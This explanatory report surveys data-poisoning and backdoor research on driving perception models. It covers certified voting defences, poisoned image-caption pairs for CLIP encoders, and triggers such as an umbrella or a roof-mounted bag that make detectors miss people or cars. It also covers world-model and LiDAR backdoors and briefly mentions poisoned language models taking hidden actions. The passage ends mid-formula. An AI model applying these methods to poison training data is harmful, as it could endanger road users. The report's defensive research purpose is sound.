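Suppose that 1,000 models vote on an image, 800 for "stop" and 200 for "speed limit". Each changed vote reduces the lead of 600 by two, so the result holds against about 300 added samples, whatever they contain. In general, the number of added samples a vote can withstand is half the gap between the two leading classes, rounded down, with a small correction for ties. Replacing an image counts as two changes, because it removes one sample and adds another, possibly in a different part. The same result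 is therefore guaranteed to hold against only about 150 replaced images if an attacker swaps the pictures at listed web addresses.

The developer does not have to find the poisoned samples or know the trigger. According to *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023), the guarantee extends to backdoors as long as the trigger would not fool the models without any poisoning.

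The cost is accuracy, because each model sees so little data. Levine and Feizi reported these results, in which the last column is the number of added or removed samples at which half of the test images were still both correct and guaranteed:

| Dataset | Training images | Parts | Accuracy | Guaranteed number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 60,000 | 1,200 | 95.85% | 448 (0.75%) |
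| MNIST | 60,000 | 3,000 | 93.36% | 509 (0.85%) |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 50,000 | 50 | 70.16% | 9 (0.018%) |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 250 | 55.65% | 5 (0.010%) |
| German traffic signs | 39,209 | 50 | 89.20% | 20 (0.051%) |
| German traffic signs | 39,209 | 100 | 55.90% | 4 (0.010%) |

With 100 parts, each traffic-sign model had about 390 images for 43 classes, and on average the models were right only 35.64% of the time. Using more parts raises the highest possible guarantee, k/2, but weakens the models until they no longer agree. The conjecture's N/n applies here too, because if each model needs n samples, the developer can make only N/n parts. Wang and colleagues conclude that the method is the best possible up to a constant factor if the conjecture is true and the models learn as efficiently as possible. They also show that better data augmentation (training on altered copies of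 the images) roughly doubled the guarantee on CIFAR-10 and tripled it on traffic signs without lowering accuracy. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) improves the guarantee by reusing each sample in several models.

The results are much better if the attacker can change only labels, as a dishonest annotator can, because all the models can then share features learned from the whole set of unlabelled images. On traffic signs, Levine and Feizi's version for this case split the data into 400 parts and kept 95.80% accuracy, with a guarantee that covered up to 176 changed labels, or 0.45% of the total.

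Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, found that so many parts may be unnecessary. The original guarantee assumes that one false label can always change a model's vote. They instead calculated how many false labels each model could withstand. On CIFAR-10, their guarantee held against a median of 219 changed labels with 10 parts, compared with 173 with 1,000. Levine and Feizi had reached 392 with 1,000 parts and different models. The calculation is exact only for infinitely wide networks, but it suggests that a developer could get a useful guarantee without training hundreds of models.

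Voting now also works for text. In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) divided 50,000 examples of software-tool use among 500 copies of a small language model. The median guarantee covered 249 altered examples, or 0.5% of the data, close to the maximum of 250. Together, the copies chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning. When a single graphics processor ran the copies one after another, an answer took 150 seconds instead of 0.3. Running them all at once would remove the delay but need far more hardware, a serious obstacle in a car.

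The guarantee covers only the fine-tuning data, because all 500 copies started from the same pretrained model. A road-scene detector would have the same weakness, since every copy would inherit any backdoor in the shared encoder and all of them could vote for the same wrong answer.

Fleet data raise another difficulty because one object beside a road can appear in many recordings. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) extends the method to data whose samples are connected, by counting how many parts a single poisoned object can affect. If one altered street corner could affect ten parts, the result of the 800-to-200 vote would hold against about 30 such corners instead of 300. A carmaker could limit this by keeping all recordings of the same place in one part, but that requires location data that an attacker can't falsify.

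## Experiments on image encoders trained on scraped image-text pairs

Many detectors can share one encoder, and the developers who download it can rarely inspect its training data. In experiments, a handful of false image-text pairs among millions made an encoder misjudge one chosen picture, and a few hundred planted a backdoor. Whether a backdoor carries over to a detector depends largely on how much of the encoder the developer retrains.

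### How an encoder learns from captions

CLIP consists of two networks, one for images and one for text. Each turns its input into a list of numbers called an embedding. Training takes a batch of image-caption pairs, often a thousand or more, and scores every picture against every caption by how closely their embeddings point in the same direction. It then adjusts both networks to raise the scores of the matching pairs and lower the scores of all the other combinations. For picture i, the quantity to reduce is

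loss_i = −ln( e^(s_ii) / Σ_j e^(s_ij) )

where s_ij is the score of picture i with caption j. A second term does the same for each caption.

Suppose a model gives a picture of a stop sign a score of 5 with the caption "stop sign at a junction", 3 with "traffic on a wet road" and 1 with "60 speed limit sign". If the dataset pairs the picture with the first caption, the loss is 0.14 and the model barely changes. If an attacker has paired it with the third caption, the loss is 4.1, and training pushes that pair's score up about seven times as hard. A false pair therefore has much more influence than a true one until the model has learned it.

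Users can classify a new picture by comparing it with captions such as "a photo of a stop sign" and choosing the closest. Researchers call this zero-shot classification because it needs no labelled examples. If false pairs have moved one picture close to speed-limit captions, the model will classify that picture as a speed-limit sign. To plant a backdoor, the attacker adds the same pattern to many different pictures and pairs them all with captions about the target. Because the pictures share only that pattern, the model links it to those captions.

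The attacker can't be sure of this result, because the model could fit a false pair by moving the caption's embedding instead of the picture's. Varied captions make that less likely, since it is easier to move one picture's embedding than those of many captions. An attacker who buys expired domains would normally get varied captions anyway, because different people wrote them.

### Three false pairs in three million

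In the first study of this kind of attack, *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (2021), Nicholas Carlini and Andreas Terzis trained CLIP-style models on the 3 million image-text pairs of CC3M. With three false pairs, or 0.0001% of the data, the models put a chosen picture in the attacker's chosen class, out of 1,000 classes, 40% of the time. Earlier attacks on models that learn partly from unlabelled images had needed about 0.1%.

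Backdoors required more poisoned pairs. When the trigger was a checkerboard patch covering less than 1% of the image, an attack with 300 poisoned pairs (0.01%) succeeded about 50% of the time. Accuracy on images without the patch did not fall measurably. Larger models were easier to backdoor. The attack never worked on a model with 1 million parameters, worked erratically at 5 million and worked every time at 30 million.

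Two details limit how far these results apply to a road-scene detector. Carlini and Terzis let the attacker choose both the picture and the caption, which a buyer of expired domains cannot do. They also found that a backdoor could work in zero-shot classification but fail when they trained a simple classifier on the encoder's output. A detector is likewise trained on the encoder's output, without captions.

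### 1,000 replaced images in LAION-400M

Carlini and colleagues later tested whether an attack works when the attacker cannot change the captions. They picked ten classes from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. For each class, they found 1,000 entries in LAION-400M with captions that named the class and images hosted on expired domains that were for sale. In their own copy of the dataset, they replaced all 1,000 images with a single unrelated picture to try to make the model assign that picture to the class.

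They did the same with ten harmless pictures and captions that LAION's index marked as unsafe. They wanted Stable Diffusion's safety filter, which relies on CLIP embeddings, to flag the pictures. The domains for each set of ten would have cost at most $1,000 in total.

The researchers trained one model with all the replacements in place. The misclassification worked for six of the ten target pictures. The paper gives the success rate of the false flags as above 90% in one passage and 90% in another, and 90% of ten pictures is nine. Each picture's 1,000 copies were 0.00025% of the dataset, and the 20 attacks together replaced about 0.005%. The success rates are rough because they come from a single training run with few targets. Six successes out of ten are compatible with a true rate from about 26% to 88%.

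The copies were identical, so over 32 passes through the data the model trained on each target picture about 32,000 times. Removing duplicate images would have stopped this version of the attack. But Carlini and Terzis argue that such filters are designed to clean data rather than stop attackers, and that slightly altered copies would get past a filter that only removes exact matches.

Both aims involved one exact image. That would suit an attacker who wants a particular image to trip a content filter, but not one who wants to fool a car's detector, because a car's camera almost never records the same image twice. Attacking a detector would require a backdoor, and nobody appears to have published a test of one on a dataset of this size.

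Suitable captions are much scarcer than cheap images. If the attacker bought the domains with the most images per dollar, $60 would buy about 40,000 images, and about one caption in 40 would have to name the target to yield 1,000 useful images. For $1,000, the required share would be one in 200. That might be realistic for a common word, but "stop sign" is probably far rarer. Choosing domains by their captions would cost more per image, but fewer than 1,000 images might be enough, since the researchers didn't test smaller numbers.

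### False captions and training without captions

An attacker who publishes a page before the crawl can write the caption too. In *ToxicTextCLIP*, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) changed only the pictures' captions. They trained models on 1 million pairs and gave each of 24 target pictures 35 false captions, or 0.0035% of the data per picture. With captions written to fit the wrong class closely, the attack worked on 23 of the 24 pictures in a dataset drawn from CC3M, compared with 15 for an earlier method. They also planted backdoors, but the trigger was a word or sentence in a text query, so images from a camera would not activate them.

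Some encoders are trained without captions. In one common form of self-supervised training, the model learns to produce similar embeddings for two altered versions of the same picture and dissimilar embeddings for different pictures. The attacker cannot name the target in a caption and must link it to the trigger through images alone. *Backdooring Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning by Noisy Alignment* (2025) reports success rates above 50% at a poisoning rate of 0.2%, which is 20 times the rate that gave a similar result with captions in 2021. The two experiments used different data and models, but the gap suggests that encoders trained without captions are harder for an outsider to poison.

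### Does a fixed number still work in a larger image dataset?

The doses in the captioned experiments were:

| Study | Training pairs | Poison count per target | Poisoning rate | Aim | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Terzis | 3 million | 3 | 0.0001% | One picture | 40% |
| Carlini and Terzis | 15 million | 15 | 0.0001% | One picture | 20% |
| Carlini and colleagues | 408 million | 1,000 | 0.00025% | One picture | 60% |
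| Yao and colleagues | 1 million | 35 | 0.0035% | One picture | 96% |
| Carlini and Terzis | 3 million | 300 | 0.01% | Visual backdoor | 50% |

For attacks on single pictures, success seems to depend more on the share of false pairs in the dataset than on their number, unlike in language models, where the number needed is nearly constant. Fifteen false pairs among 15 million worked less often than three among 3 million, and the LAION test used 1,000. The datasets, models and captions all differed, so this is only weak evidence.

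Only the 2021 study seems to have held the number of poisoned images fixed while the dataset grew. With eight models at each data point, it found that 300 poisoned pairs stayed effective across a 60-fold range of dataset sizes, but 75 did not. To save computation, the researchers measured the similarity between embeddings of triggered images, which correlates with attack success but does not measure it directly.

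Yao and colleagues also varied the size of the dataset while keeping the poisoning rate fixed, so the number of poisoned samples grew with the dataset. Attack success rose quickly and then levelled off. It should have stayed flat if only the rate mattered, so the number of poisoned samples evidently matters up to a point. The test does not show whether a fixed number of poisoned samples would remain effective as clean data is added.

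No published experiment appears to cover the range between 3 million pairs and the hundreds of millions or billions in a web-scale dataset, so it is unclear whether an attacker needs a fixed number of poisoned pairs or a fixed share of the dataset. If a backdoor in LAION-400M needs 300 images with suitable captions, about one in 670 of the 200,000 images that $1,000 would have bought must have a caption that mentions the target. If it needs 0.01% of the dataset, the attacker must find about 41,000 suitable captions, or one in five, which is hardly possible for any particular kind of road sign.

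### What a detector inherits from its encoder

A detector keeps CLIP's image network and usually discards the text network, so a backdoor is a threat only if it is in the image network. In *Beyond Native Success*, Xiang, Yang and Jiang (2026) tested which network held the backdoor by swapping the image and text networks of clean and backdoored models. In their reproduction of the 2021 attack, the attack succeeded 99.99% of the time with a poisoned image network and a clean text network. The reverse combination gave 9.9%, about chance level for ten classes. A new classifier built on the frozen image features also inherited the backdoor almost completely.

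This result is more worrying than the 2021 finding that such classifiers sometimes escape. However, the backdoors that Xiang and colleagues reproduced were far stronger to begin with, and their main test used CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes. They did not test detection or segmentation, in which a model outlines each object pixel by pixel.

In *Pre-trained Trojan Attacks for Visual Recognition*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) poisoned ImageNet, trained encoders on it, then froze the encoders and trained detectors on top. The goal was to make the detector draw a box around the trigger and label it as, for example, a banana. Seven older kinds of backdoor had almost no effect in the detector, although most of them had success rates above 96% in the original classifier.

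They argue that a backdoor learned from triggers pasted onto photographs transfers badly because it depends partly on the surrounding scene, and a detector labels regions of a picture while a classifier labels the whole. The researchers then designed a backdoor to depend on the trigger alone. With 1,300 poisoned images, or 0.1% of ImageNet, its success rate in detectors was 87% to 99%. An outsider could in principle supply such images, but ImageNet has human-checked labels and only about 1.3 million pictures. The same share of LAION-400M would be about 400,000 poisoned images.

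The attack was weaker on an encoder trained without labels, where 37.6% of triggers produced a false object. The researchers had to retrain the encoder themselves with a special objective to reach that rate, which someone who only posts pictures online could not do.

### When the developer retrains the encoder

Freezing the encoder saves computing power, but developers of driving systems often retrain at least part of it. When Liu and colleagues retrained the last one, two or three of the encoder's five stages on clean detection data, the success rate of their purpose-built backdoor fell from 88% to below 20% within six passes over the data. They always left the first two stages frozen, so retraining the whole encoder might have lowered the rate further.

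Their test closest to use in a car involved KITTI, a dataset of road scenes, and two detectors that estimate objects' 3D positions from camera images. With backdoored encoders, the trigger produced a phantom car in 11.9% of cases for one detector and 10.4% for the other, compared with none for clean encoders. The backdoored versions were also less accurate on clean scenes, which a careful developer might notice. An attacker could not rely on a trigger that works about one time in ten, but it would still be dangerous beside a busy road.

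The amount of clean training and the attacker's preparation both affect how much of a backdoor survives:

| Study | How the attacker introduced the fault | Clean training afterwards | Remaining success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, seven older attacks | Mostly poisoned data | Detector on a frozen encoder | 0–9% |
| Liu and colleagues, purpose-built | Poisoned data | Detector on a frozen encoder | 87–99% |
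| Liu and colleagues, purpose-built | Poisoned data | Detector and part of the encoder | Below 20% |
| Yao and colleagues | False captions for single pictures | CLIP on 100,000 clean pairs | 75% |
| *Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders* (2025) | Direct tampering with the encoder | CLIP on 30,000 clean images | 94% |

The rows from Liu and colleagues are a better guide to a road-scene model than the last two rows, which look alarming beside the third. In the experiments behind those last two rows, CLIP kept training on general pictures instead of learning a new task, whereas fine-tuning for detection changes what the encoder has to represent.

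Retraining the whole encoder does not reliably remove a backdoor designed to survive it. Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues (2026) found in *Poison-then-Hide* that earlier backdoors of this type often fell to success rates of 1–3% when the user retrained the whole encoder. Their own version stays dormant in the published encoder and becomes active when the user fine-tunes it on clean data, with success rates of up to 97%. In one test on aerial photographs, the trigger made the model label 94% of images "parking lot", even though the attacker's data and the user's came from different collections. The rate was 87% among images that did not show parking lots and that the model had not already mislabelled as parking lots without the trigger.

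The experiments covered CLIP and DINOv2 encoders as well as older networks, but only on classification. The attacker must control the encoder's training and guess the user's task well enough to collect similar pictures. The threat therefore comes from whoever publishes an encoder, not from a stranger who alters images on the web.

No study seems to have followed poisoned web pairs through a CLIP-style encoder into a fully fine-tuned detector. Results from the separate stages suggest that full fine-tuning would probably leave an ordinary backdoor from scraped data weak or absent, and that keeping the encoder frozen is much riskier.

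A detector with a clean encoder can still have a backdoor, because an attacker can add one while adapting the model. *Backdoor Attacks on Open Vocabulary Object Detectors via Multi-Modal Prompt Tuning* (2025) describes such an attack on Grounding DINO, which detects objects that a user names in text. Prompt tuning adapts a model by training a small set of extra inputs, so the attack can leave the encoder unchanged. *CLIP-Inspector* (Jindal, Anand and colleagues, 2026) therefore tests the whole adapted model for such backdoors.

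## Experiments on camera-based object detection and segmentation

An attacker can also plant a backdoor by poisoning the labelled images that developers use to train the detector itself. In published experiments, such backdoors have made people, cars and a delivery rider disappear from a model's output, often with success rates above 90%. But most of these attacks poisoned well over 1% of the training set, and most used triggers that the researchers added digitally.

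### One image, many objects

An image classifier assigns one label to each picture, and a backdoor changes that label. An object detector instead outputs a list of objects, each with a box and a class. It scores many candidate boxes for every class, then drops those that score low or duplicate a better box. Two-stage detectors such as Faster R-CNN first select regions likely to contain objects and then classify them, while one-stage detectors such as the YOLO family do both at once (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026, *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift*).

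A predicted box is correct if it has the right class and overlaps the annotated box sufficiently. The usual measure of overlap is intersection over union:

IoU = area shared by the two boxes / total area they cover

If two 10 by 10 pixel boxes are offset sideways by 2 pixels, they share 80 of the 120 pixels they cover together, so their IoU is 0.67. Most studies require an IoU of at least 0.5.

An attacker can therefore add an entry to the list, remove one or change its class. Chan, Dong and colleagues (2022), in *BadDet*, defined four attacks on this basis:

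- **Object generation:** the trigger makes the detector report something that isn't there, such as a person on an empty motorway.
- **Regional misclassification:** a trigger on an object changes that object's class.
- **Global misclassification:** a single trigger in the corner of the image changes the class of every object.
- **Object disappearance:** a trigger on an object makes the detector miss it.

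*ODPure* (2026) still uses all of these except the global attack. Wang and colleagues describe a later attack in which one trigger makes objects appear, disappear and change class across the whole scene.

To plant these backdoors, the attacker adds the trigger to some training images and edits their labels by adding a box, changing a class name or deleting a box. Deleting a box works because a detector learns to treat any region without a box as background. Dunnett and colleagues therefore describe disappearance as misclassification with "background" as the target class.

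### The 2022 experiments

Chan and colleagues trained Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3 on COCO and on PASCAL VOC, an older and smaller collection of everyday photographs. They used a half-transparent chessboard pattern as the trigger and "person" as the target class. Object-generation attacks succeeded 95–98% of the time with 10% of the images poisoned. Disappearance attacks succeeded only 55–80% of the time with 20% poisoned, and the two kinds of misclassification attack succeeded 47–88% of the time with 30% poisoned.

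Generation was probably the easiest because the detector only has to recognise the trigger and report one box there. To make a person vanish, the trigger must outweigh everything that looks like a person, in every candidate box that covers them. Clean models missed fewer than 5% of the people who carried the trigger, so it was not simply hiding them from view.

These doses are far beyond what most outsiders could supply. In COCO's standard training set of 118,287 images, 10% is about 11,800 images and 30% is about 35,500. Chan and colleagues tested one much smaller dose. They poisoned 1% of the images to make the detector miss sheep, and the attack worked 37% of the time.

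They also tested fine-tuning a whole backdoored detector, not just an encoder, on clean images. After training on poisoned COCO images and then on clean VOC images, the models still reported false people in 92–94% of cases and missed real ones in 51–63%. Regional misclassification fell from about 60% to 18%. The researchers think it fell because the two datasets define some classes differently. For example, "tv" includes computer monitors in VOC but not in COCO, and the trigger made the models label only 5% of "tv" objects as people, compared with 38% of cars.

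### Later tests of the same attacks

Dunnett and colleagues found that misclassification attacks often leave the true class in place, and that disappearance attacks are weaker than earlier papers suggested. They re-ran two disappearance attacks that rely only on poisoned data, using three detectors trained on COCO. The success rate was between 29% and 44% in five of the six combinations of attack and detector, and 98% in the sixth, which used the DINO detector (a different network from the DINOv2 encoder).

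One of the two attacks, Align, uses only correct labels. The attacker puts triggers on empty background, and the detector learns to report nothing where a trigger appears. Align's success rate was only 32–38%, partly because its training triggers were all the same size, while the test triggers scaled with the objects. When Dunnett and colleagues varied the trigger size during training, the success rate rose to 55–80%. Because the labels stay correct, someone who can only influence what cars record could in principle make this kind of change, though the experiment was digital.

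They also used photographs of real traffic signs with a physical blue square on them. An attack that changed only the training data made YOLOv5 report the wrong class for 82% of these signs, though it still found the true class for 22%. For Faster R-CNN the figures were 94% and 99%, so a car would nearly always have received the true class along with the wrong one. Raising the poisoning rate, even to 100%, did not eliminate these correct detections in every detector.

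The attack proposed in *BadDet+* avoids the problem by penalising the model during training whenever it still recognises an object with the trigger. With half the images poisoned and the trigger in a fixed position, the model missed 93–98% of signs in digital tests and 60–85% in the photographs. An outsider who supplies only data cannot add this penalty, so these figures apply to a dishonest contractor who runs the training.

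### A person under an umbrella

*CIS-BA*, published in December 2025, reached higher success rates with much less poisoned data and without changing any image. Its trigger is a spatial relation between two objects, a person holding an umbrella overhead, and is defined using only their annotated boxes. The top of the person's box must lie between the top and bottom of the umbrella's box, and the umbrella's box must extend past the person's on both sides.

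The researchers found 3,645 pairs that fit this rule in 1,779 of COCO's training images, or 1.5% of them. They either relabelled the person in each pair as a stop sign or deleted the person's box. They then fine-tuned pretrained YOLOv3 and YOLOv8 models for 10 and 15 passes through the data, with ordinary settings. Mean average precision on clean test images fell by at most 0.9 points.

They tested the models on nine iPhone videos totalling 17,100 frames. In six videos, the person stayed under the umbrella while the lighting, viewing angle and distance (up to 17 metres) changed, and the attacks succeeded in 99–100% of frames on average. In the other three, the umbrella moved in and out of position, and average success was 95–98%. When the umbrella was out of position, the backdoor activated by mistake in 0.5–3.9% of frames on average, though the rate for YOLOv8 was 11% in one video. Most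 of these errors occurred when the umbrella was close to the limits of the rule.

This is good evidence that a backdoor can work on real camera images without a sticker or a printed pattern, but weaker evidence about traffic. The camera stood still, and the videos showed very few people and umbrellas. Neighbouring frames at 60 per second are also almost identical, so there were far fewer independent tests than frames.

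Attack success levelled off once the poisoning rate passed 0.9%, or about 1,065 images. The researchers tested this only for misclassification attacks on YOLOv3, using one video. They did not vary the size of the dataset, so it is unclear whether the attack needs about 1,000 poisoned images or about 1% of the dataset.

An everyday trigger also has disadvantages for the attacker. The attacker in *CIS-BA* could relabel every suitable image in the dataset. An annotator who handled a tenth of COCO would see only about 180 of them, and the model would learn the correct answer from the other 1,600. The researchers varied how many training images contained the trigger, but did not test what happens when only some of those images are relabelled. A developer's own test set would also contain people with umbrellas. The overall score would barely change, but a separate score for those people should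 expose the backdoor, as long as the attacker had not labelled the test set too.

### Mislabelled roads and cars

Segmentation models assign a class to every pixel, so a vehicle can distinguish the road from the pavement. Earlier backdoor studies on segmentation mostly made objects blend into the background. In *Poisoning the Pixels* (March 2026), Zhang, Tian and colleagues tested four class changes on BDD100K, a driving dataset with 10,000 images annotated for segmentation: cars to people, cars to road, empty road to cars, and pavement to road.

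The attacker adds a faint circle or triangle, the trigger, to some training images and changes their pixel labels to match the chosen error. In the main tests, which used a poisoning rate of 20%, or at most 2,000 images, the attacks changed the predicted labels of 91–98% of the targeted pixels across three models. At 5%, or at most 500 images, they still changed 88–93%, though apparently only one model was tested at this rate. A variant that made cars be labeled as road only if they were red and carried the trigger changed 92%.

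The success rates depended heavily on the object. The attack made the model classify 94% of car pixels as road, but only 75% of pedestrian pixels, 41% of rider pixels and 1% of train pixels. Zhang and colleagues attribute the result for trains to how few there are in the dataset. Because they counted pixels, a 75% success rate could mean that three in four pedestrians vanished or that every pedestrian lost three-quarters of their pixels. In the second case, the vehicle might still detect an obstacle.

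The paper describes the loss of clean accuracy as small, but this was true mainly for ConvNeXt-T, the newest of the three models, whose score fell by at most 0.6 points. The score of PSPNet, an older model, fell from 58.9 to 49.1 in the pavement attack and by more than 8 points in two others, which most developers would notice.

Zhang and colleagues suggest printing the trigger and sticking it to a parked car or the road surface, but they did not try it. The result is hard to predict, because their triggers were partly transparent overlays. A printed sticker would be opaque, and its appearance would change with the light and the viewing angle. The pavement attack also needed several triggers at once. One trigger changed only 49% of the pixels, compared with 93% for five.

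### A rider who vanishes from the predicted future

Some experimental driving systems use a video world model, a network that predicts the next camera frames from recent ones. A second network, the planner, then plans the car's path from the world model's internal representation of that future. In *BadDreamer* (June 2026), Shuai, Xie and Zeng poisoned the world model in an open system of this kind and left the planner's training data clean.

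Each training sample had four input frames and four target frames for the model to predict, all from the front camera in nuScenes, a driving dataset. The researchers inserted an oncoming delivery rider in yellow into the input frames and left the target frames unchanged, so the model learned to predict that the rider would disappear. The target frames were genuine recordings of a clear road, so a reviewer who checked only those would find nothing wrong.

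The paper reports poisoning rates of 2.5% and 5%, with 853 and 1,707 poisoned samples in each pass through the data. These percentages fit the combined total of 34,149 training and validation samples. The same counts would be about 3% and 6% of the 28,130 training samples.

| Model | Rider missing from all predicted frames | Unsafe path | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 18.8% | 17.5% | 12.5% |
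| 2.5% poisoned | 86.2% | 83.8% | 70.0% |
| 5% poisoned | 92.5% | 90.3% | 86.2% |

A path counted as unsafe if the planner kept the car moving forward when it should have slowed or given way. In one example, the clean system steered left around the rider, while the poisoned one drove straight. The planner had learned only from correct driving, so its error came from the predicted future. The poisoning did not reduce the quality of the predicted video or the accuracy of the planned paths on ordinary scenes.

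The backdoor was not very precise. A rider in blue led to both failures in 24.6% of cases and a yellow bicycle in 31.4%, so tests with ordinary cyclists might reveal a problem. The number of clips behind the success rates is also unclear, because the paper lists only 28 triggered validation samples for the higher dose, and 92.5% is not a possible share of 28.

The researchers added every rider digitally and never used the planner to control a car, even in simulation. A moving car would receive new frames several times a second and might detect the rider in a later one. The attacker would also need to edit video files, because staging a scene beside the road cannot remove a rider from the recording.

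### The doses side by side

The table covers only camera tasks because LiDAR attacks alter point clouds and need separate treatment. The counts for Chan and colleagues are based on the assumption that they used COCO's standard training set. The count for Dunnett and colleagues is estimated from their statement that 50 images were about 2% of the training data.

| Study and task | Dataset | Poisoning rate | Poison count | Access to labels | Success | Loss of clean accuracy | Test |
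|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues, generation | COCO, VOC | 10% | 11,800 (COCO) | Adds boxes | 95–98% | Under 10% | Digital |
| Chan and colleagues, regional misclassification | COCO, VOC | 30% | 35,500 (COCO) | Changes classes | 59–88% | Under 10% | Digital |
| Chan and colleagues, global misclassification | COCO, VOC | 30% | 35,500 (COCO) | Changes classes | 47–76% | Under 10% | Digital |
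| Chan and colleagues, disappearance | COCO, VOC | 20% | 23,700 (COCO) | Deletes boxes | 55–80% | Under 10% | Digital |
| Dunnett and colleagues, disappearance | Traffic signs | 50% | About 1,250 | Controls training | 93–98% digital, 60–85% physical | 1–6 points | Both |
| *CIS-BA*, misclassification and disappearance | COCO | 1.5% | 1,779 | Changes labels only | 95–100% of frames | Up to 0.9 points | Physical |
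| Zhang and colleagues, segmentation | BDD100K | 20% | At most 2,000 | Changes pixel labels | 91–98% of pixels | 0.1–10 points | Digital |
| Zhang and colleagues, segmentation | BDD100K | 5% | At most 500 | Changes pixel labels | 88–93% of pixels | Not reported | Digital |
| Shuai and colleagues, future prediction | nuScenes | 5% | 1,707 per pass | None; edits input frames | 86% for both failures | None | Digital |

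The poisoning rates in these experiments are thousands of times higher than in language-model pretraining, where 250 documents, or 0.00016% of the training text, were enough to make the largest model write gibberish. The numbers of poisoned samples are much closer. Fine-tuned language models needed 50 to 90 samples to switch language and at least 750 to take a hidden action. The attack in *CIS-BA* levelled off at about 1,065 images, and the segmentation attack worked with 500 or fewer.

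Much of the difference in rates therefore comes from dataset size. The camera studies also mostly picked a rate in advance instead of looking for the lowest rate that worked, so a lower rate might have been enough.

The counts are not directly comparable either. A language model usually trains on each pretraining document once, while YOLOv3 trained on each of the 1,779 umbrella images ten times. One image can also contain several triggered objects, and a segmentation model learns from each altered pixel separately. The measures of success differ too, ranging from a rise in perplexity to a share of video frames.

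More importantly, none of these camera studies kept the number of poisoned images fixed while adding clean ones, the test that showed that the poisoned share of the data mattered little for language models. Suppose a carmaker trains on ten million labelled frames. If the umbrella backdoor needs about 1,065 images regardless of dataset size, an attacker must alter roughly one frame in 9,400. If it needs 0.9% of the dataset, the attacker must alter 90,000 frames, which would probably require control of a large part of the annotation work.

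## Experiments on LiDAR and sensor-fusion models

A real object returns a different set of LiDAR points in every scan, so an attacker can't reuse one fixed set of points the way they can paste the same patch of pixels into many photographs. Researchers have still built backdoors that make detectors miss cars or underestimate their size in real scans, by poisoning 5–15% of a small training set with simulated objects. One newer attack used only 16 poisoned frames and no false labels, but nobody has tried it with a real object.

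### Points, pillars and voxels

Kim and Kaur (2024) explain in *A Survey on Adversarial Robustness of LiDAR-based Machine Learning Perception* that each echo of a LiDAR's pulses becomes a point with three coordinates and often an intensity, the strength of the reflection. The point cloud has no grid or fixed order, and it has gaps wherever one object hides another. If a pulse does not return, the system treats the space as empty.

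Most detectors first sort the points into regular cells. VoxelNet and SECOND divide space into small blocks called voxels, which preserve information about height. PointPillars uses vertical columns, or pillars, and compresses each one into a single cell of an overhead map, which a network designed for flat images can then process.

A reliable trigger is hard to build because LiDAR points are sparse. Suppose a sensor's beams are 0.2° apart horizontally and 0.4° apart vertically. A plate 30 cm wide and 20 cm high returns about 25 points at 10 metres, but only about three at 30 metres. The plate also shrinks in a camera image, but the image has far more pixels than a LiDAR scan has points. A shiny surface also reflects most of the pulse away from the sensor unless it faces the sensor directly.

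### Balls and cargo bags on car roofs

The first backdoor attack on a LiDAR detector avoided the problem by using large objects. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Backdoor Attacks against LiDAR Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, simulated a ball with a radius of 0.4 metres on the roofs of cars in KITTI scans and deleted those cars' bounding boxes. The attacker in their scenario supplies both the recordings and the labels. They used a substitute detector to find where on the roof the ball would change the car's features most.

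They added the poisoned scans to 3,187 clean ones. At a poisoning rate of 14%, or about 519 scans, the PIXOR detector missed 92% of the cars with a simulated ball, PointPillars missed 83%, and VoxelNet missed 63%. At 2%, or about 65 scans, the attack on PIXOR still worked more than half the time. Detection of cars without the ball fell by less than 10 percentage points.

For the physical test, the researchers put a cargo bag on a parked Honda and drove a car with a LiDAR towards it. The poisoned detector missed the Honda in 96% of 187 scans, and in 97% of 130 scans when they used an exercise ball instead. A cardboard box and a suitcase, which were not in the training data, each hid the car 76% of the time. These rates are high for objects that anyone can buy, but successive scans of one car are far from independent tests.

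The paper gives no success rate for the same objects against an unpoisoned detector, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the effect comes from poisoning. Other researchers had already designed rooftop objects that hide a car from an ordinary detector, but a cargo bag is a much less specialised shape, so poisoning probably explains most of the effect.

Obvious cars without boxes would look suspicious to a reviewer, so Zhang and colleagues tested a version of the attack that leaves every real car correctly labelled. It adds clusters of points that look like background to a person but resemble cars to the detector, and attaches the trigger to these clusters. In an online survey, only 13.5% of responses recognised the clusters as vehicles. The detector trained on these scans missed the Honda with the cargo bag 94% of the time. This is effectively a clean-label attack, since the clusters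 are not vehicles and need no boxes, but the attacker must be able to edit the point clouds.

Adding correctly labelled examples of cars carrying things on their roofs weakened the backdoor only moderately. When the researchers added as many of these examples as there were poisoned scans, the attack's success rate fell from 94% to 77%. When the objects on the roofs were all cuboids, roughly the same shape as the bag, it fell to 72%.

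BadLiDet (2023) made small handcrafted changes to the raw point clouds. In *MIRAGE*, Parsons and Li (2026) describe it as highly successful against several kinds of detector. But small changes are difficult to reproduce with a real object, because few laser pulses may hit the object.

### A trigger designed around its reflection

In *MOBA*, Chaturvedi, Bagwe and colleagues (2025) tried to make a smaller object reliable by choosing its material. They scored each material by how strongly it reflects light at 905 nanometres, the wavelength most automotive LiDARs use, and weighted scattered light four times as heavily as mirror-like reflection. Titanium dioxide, a white pigment, scored highest because it scatters light in many directions.

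The trigger was a painted metal plate of about 20 by 30 cm, disguised as a "Baby on Board" sign in a car's rear window. Glass returns few LiDAR points, so a plate there stands out. To simulate it for training, the researchers estimated the paint's average reflection over all angles and used that as the intensity of every point. They also reduced the number of points with distance, as a real sensor would:

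n = s × w / d

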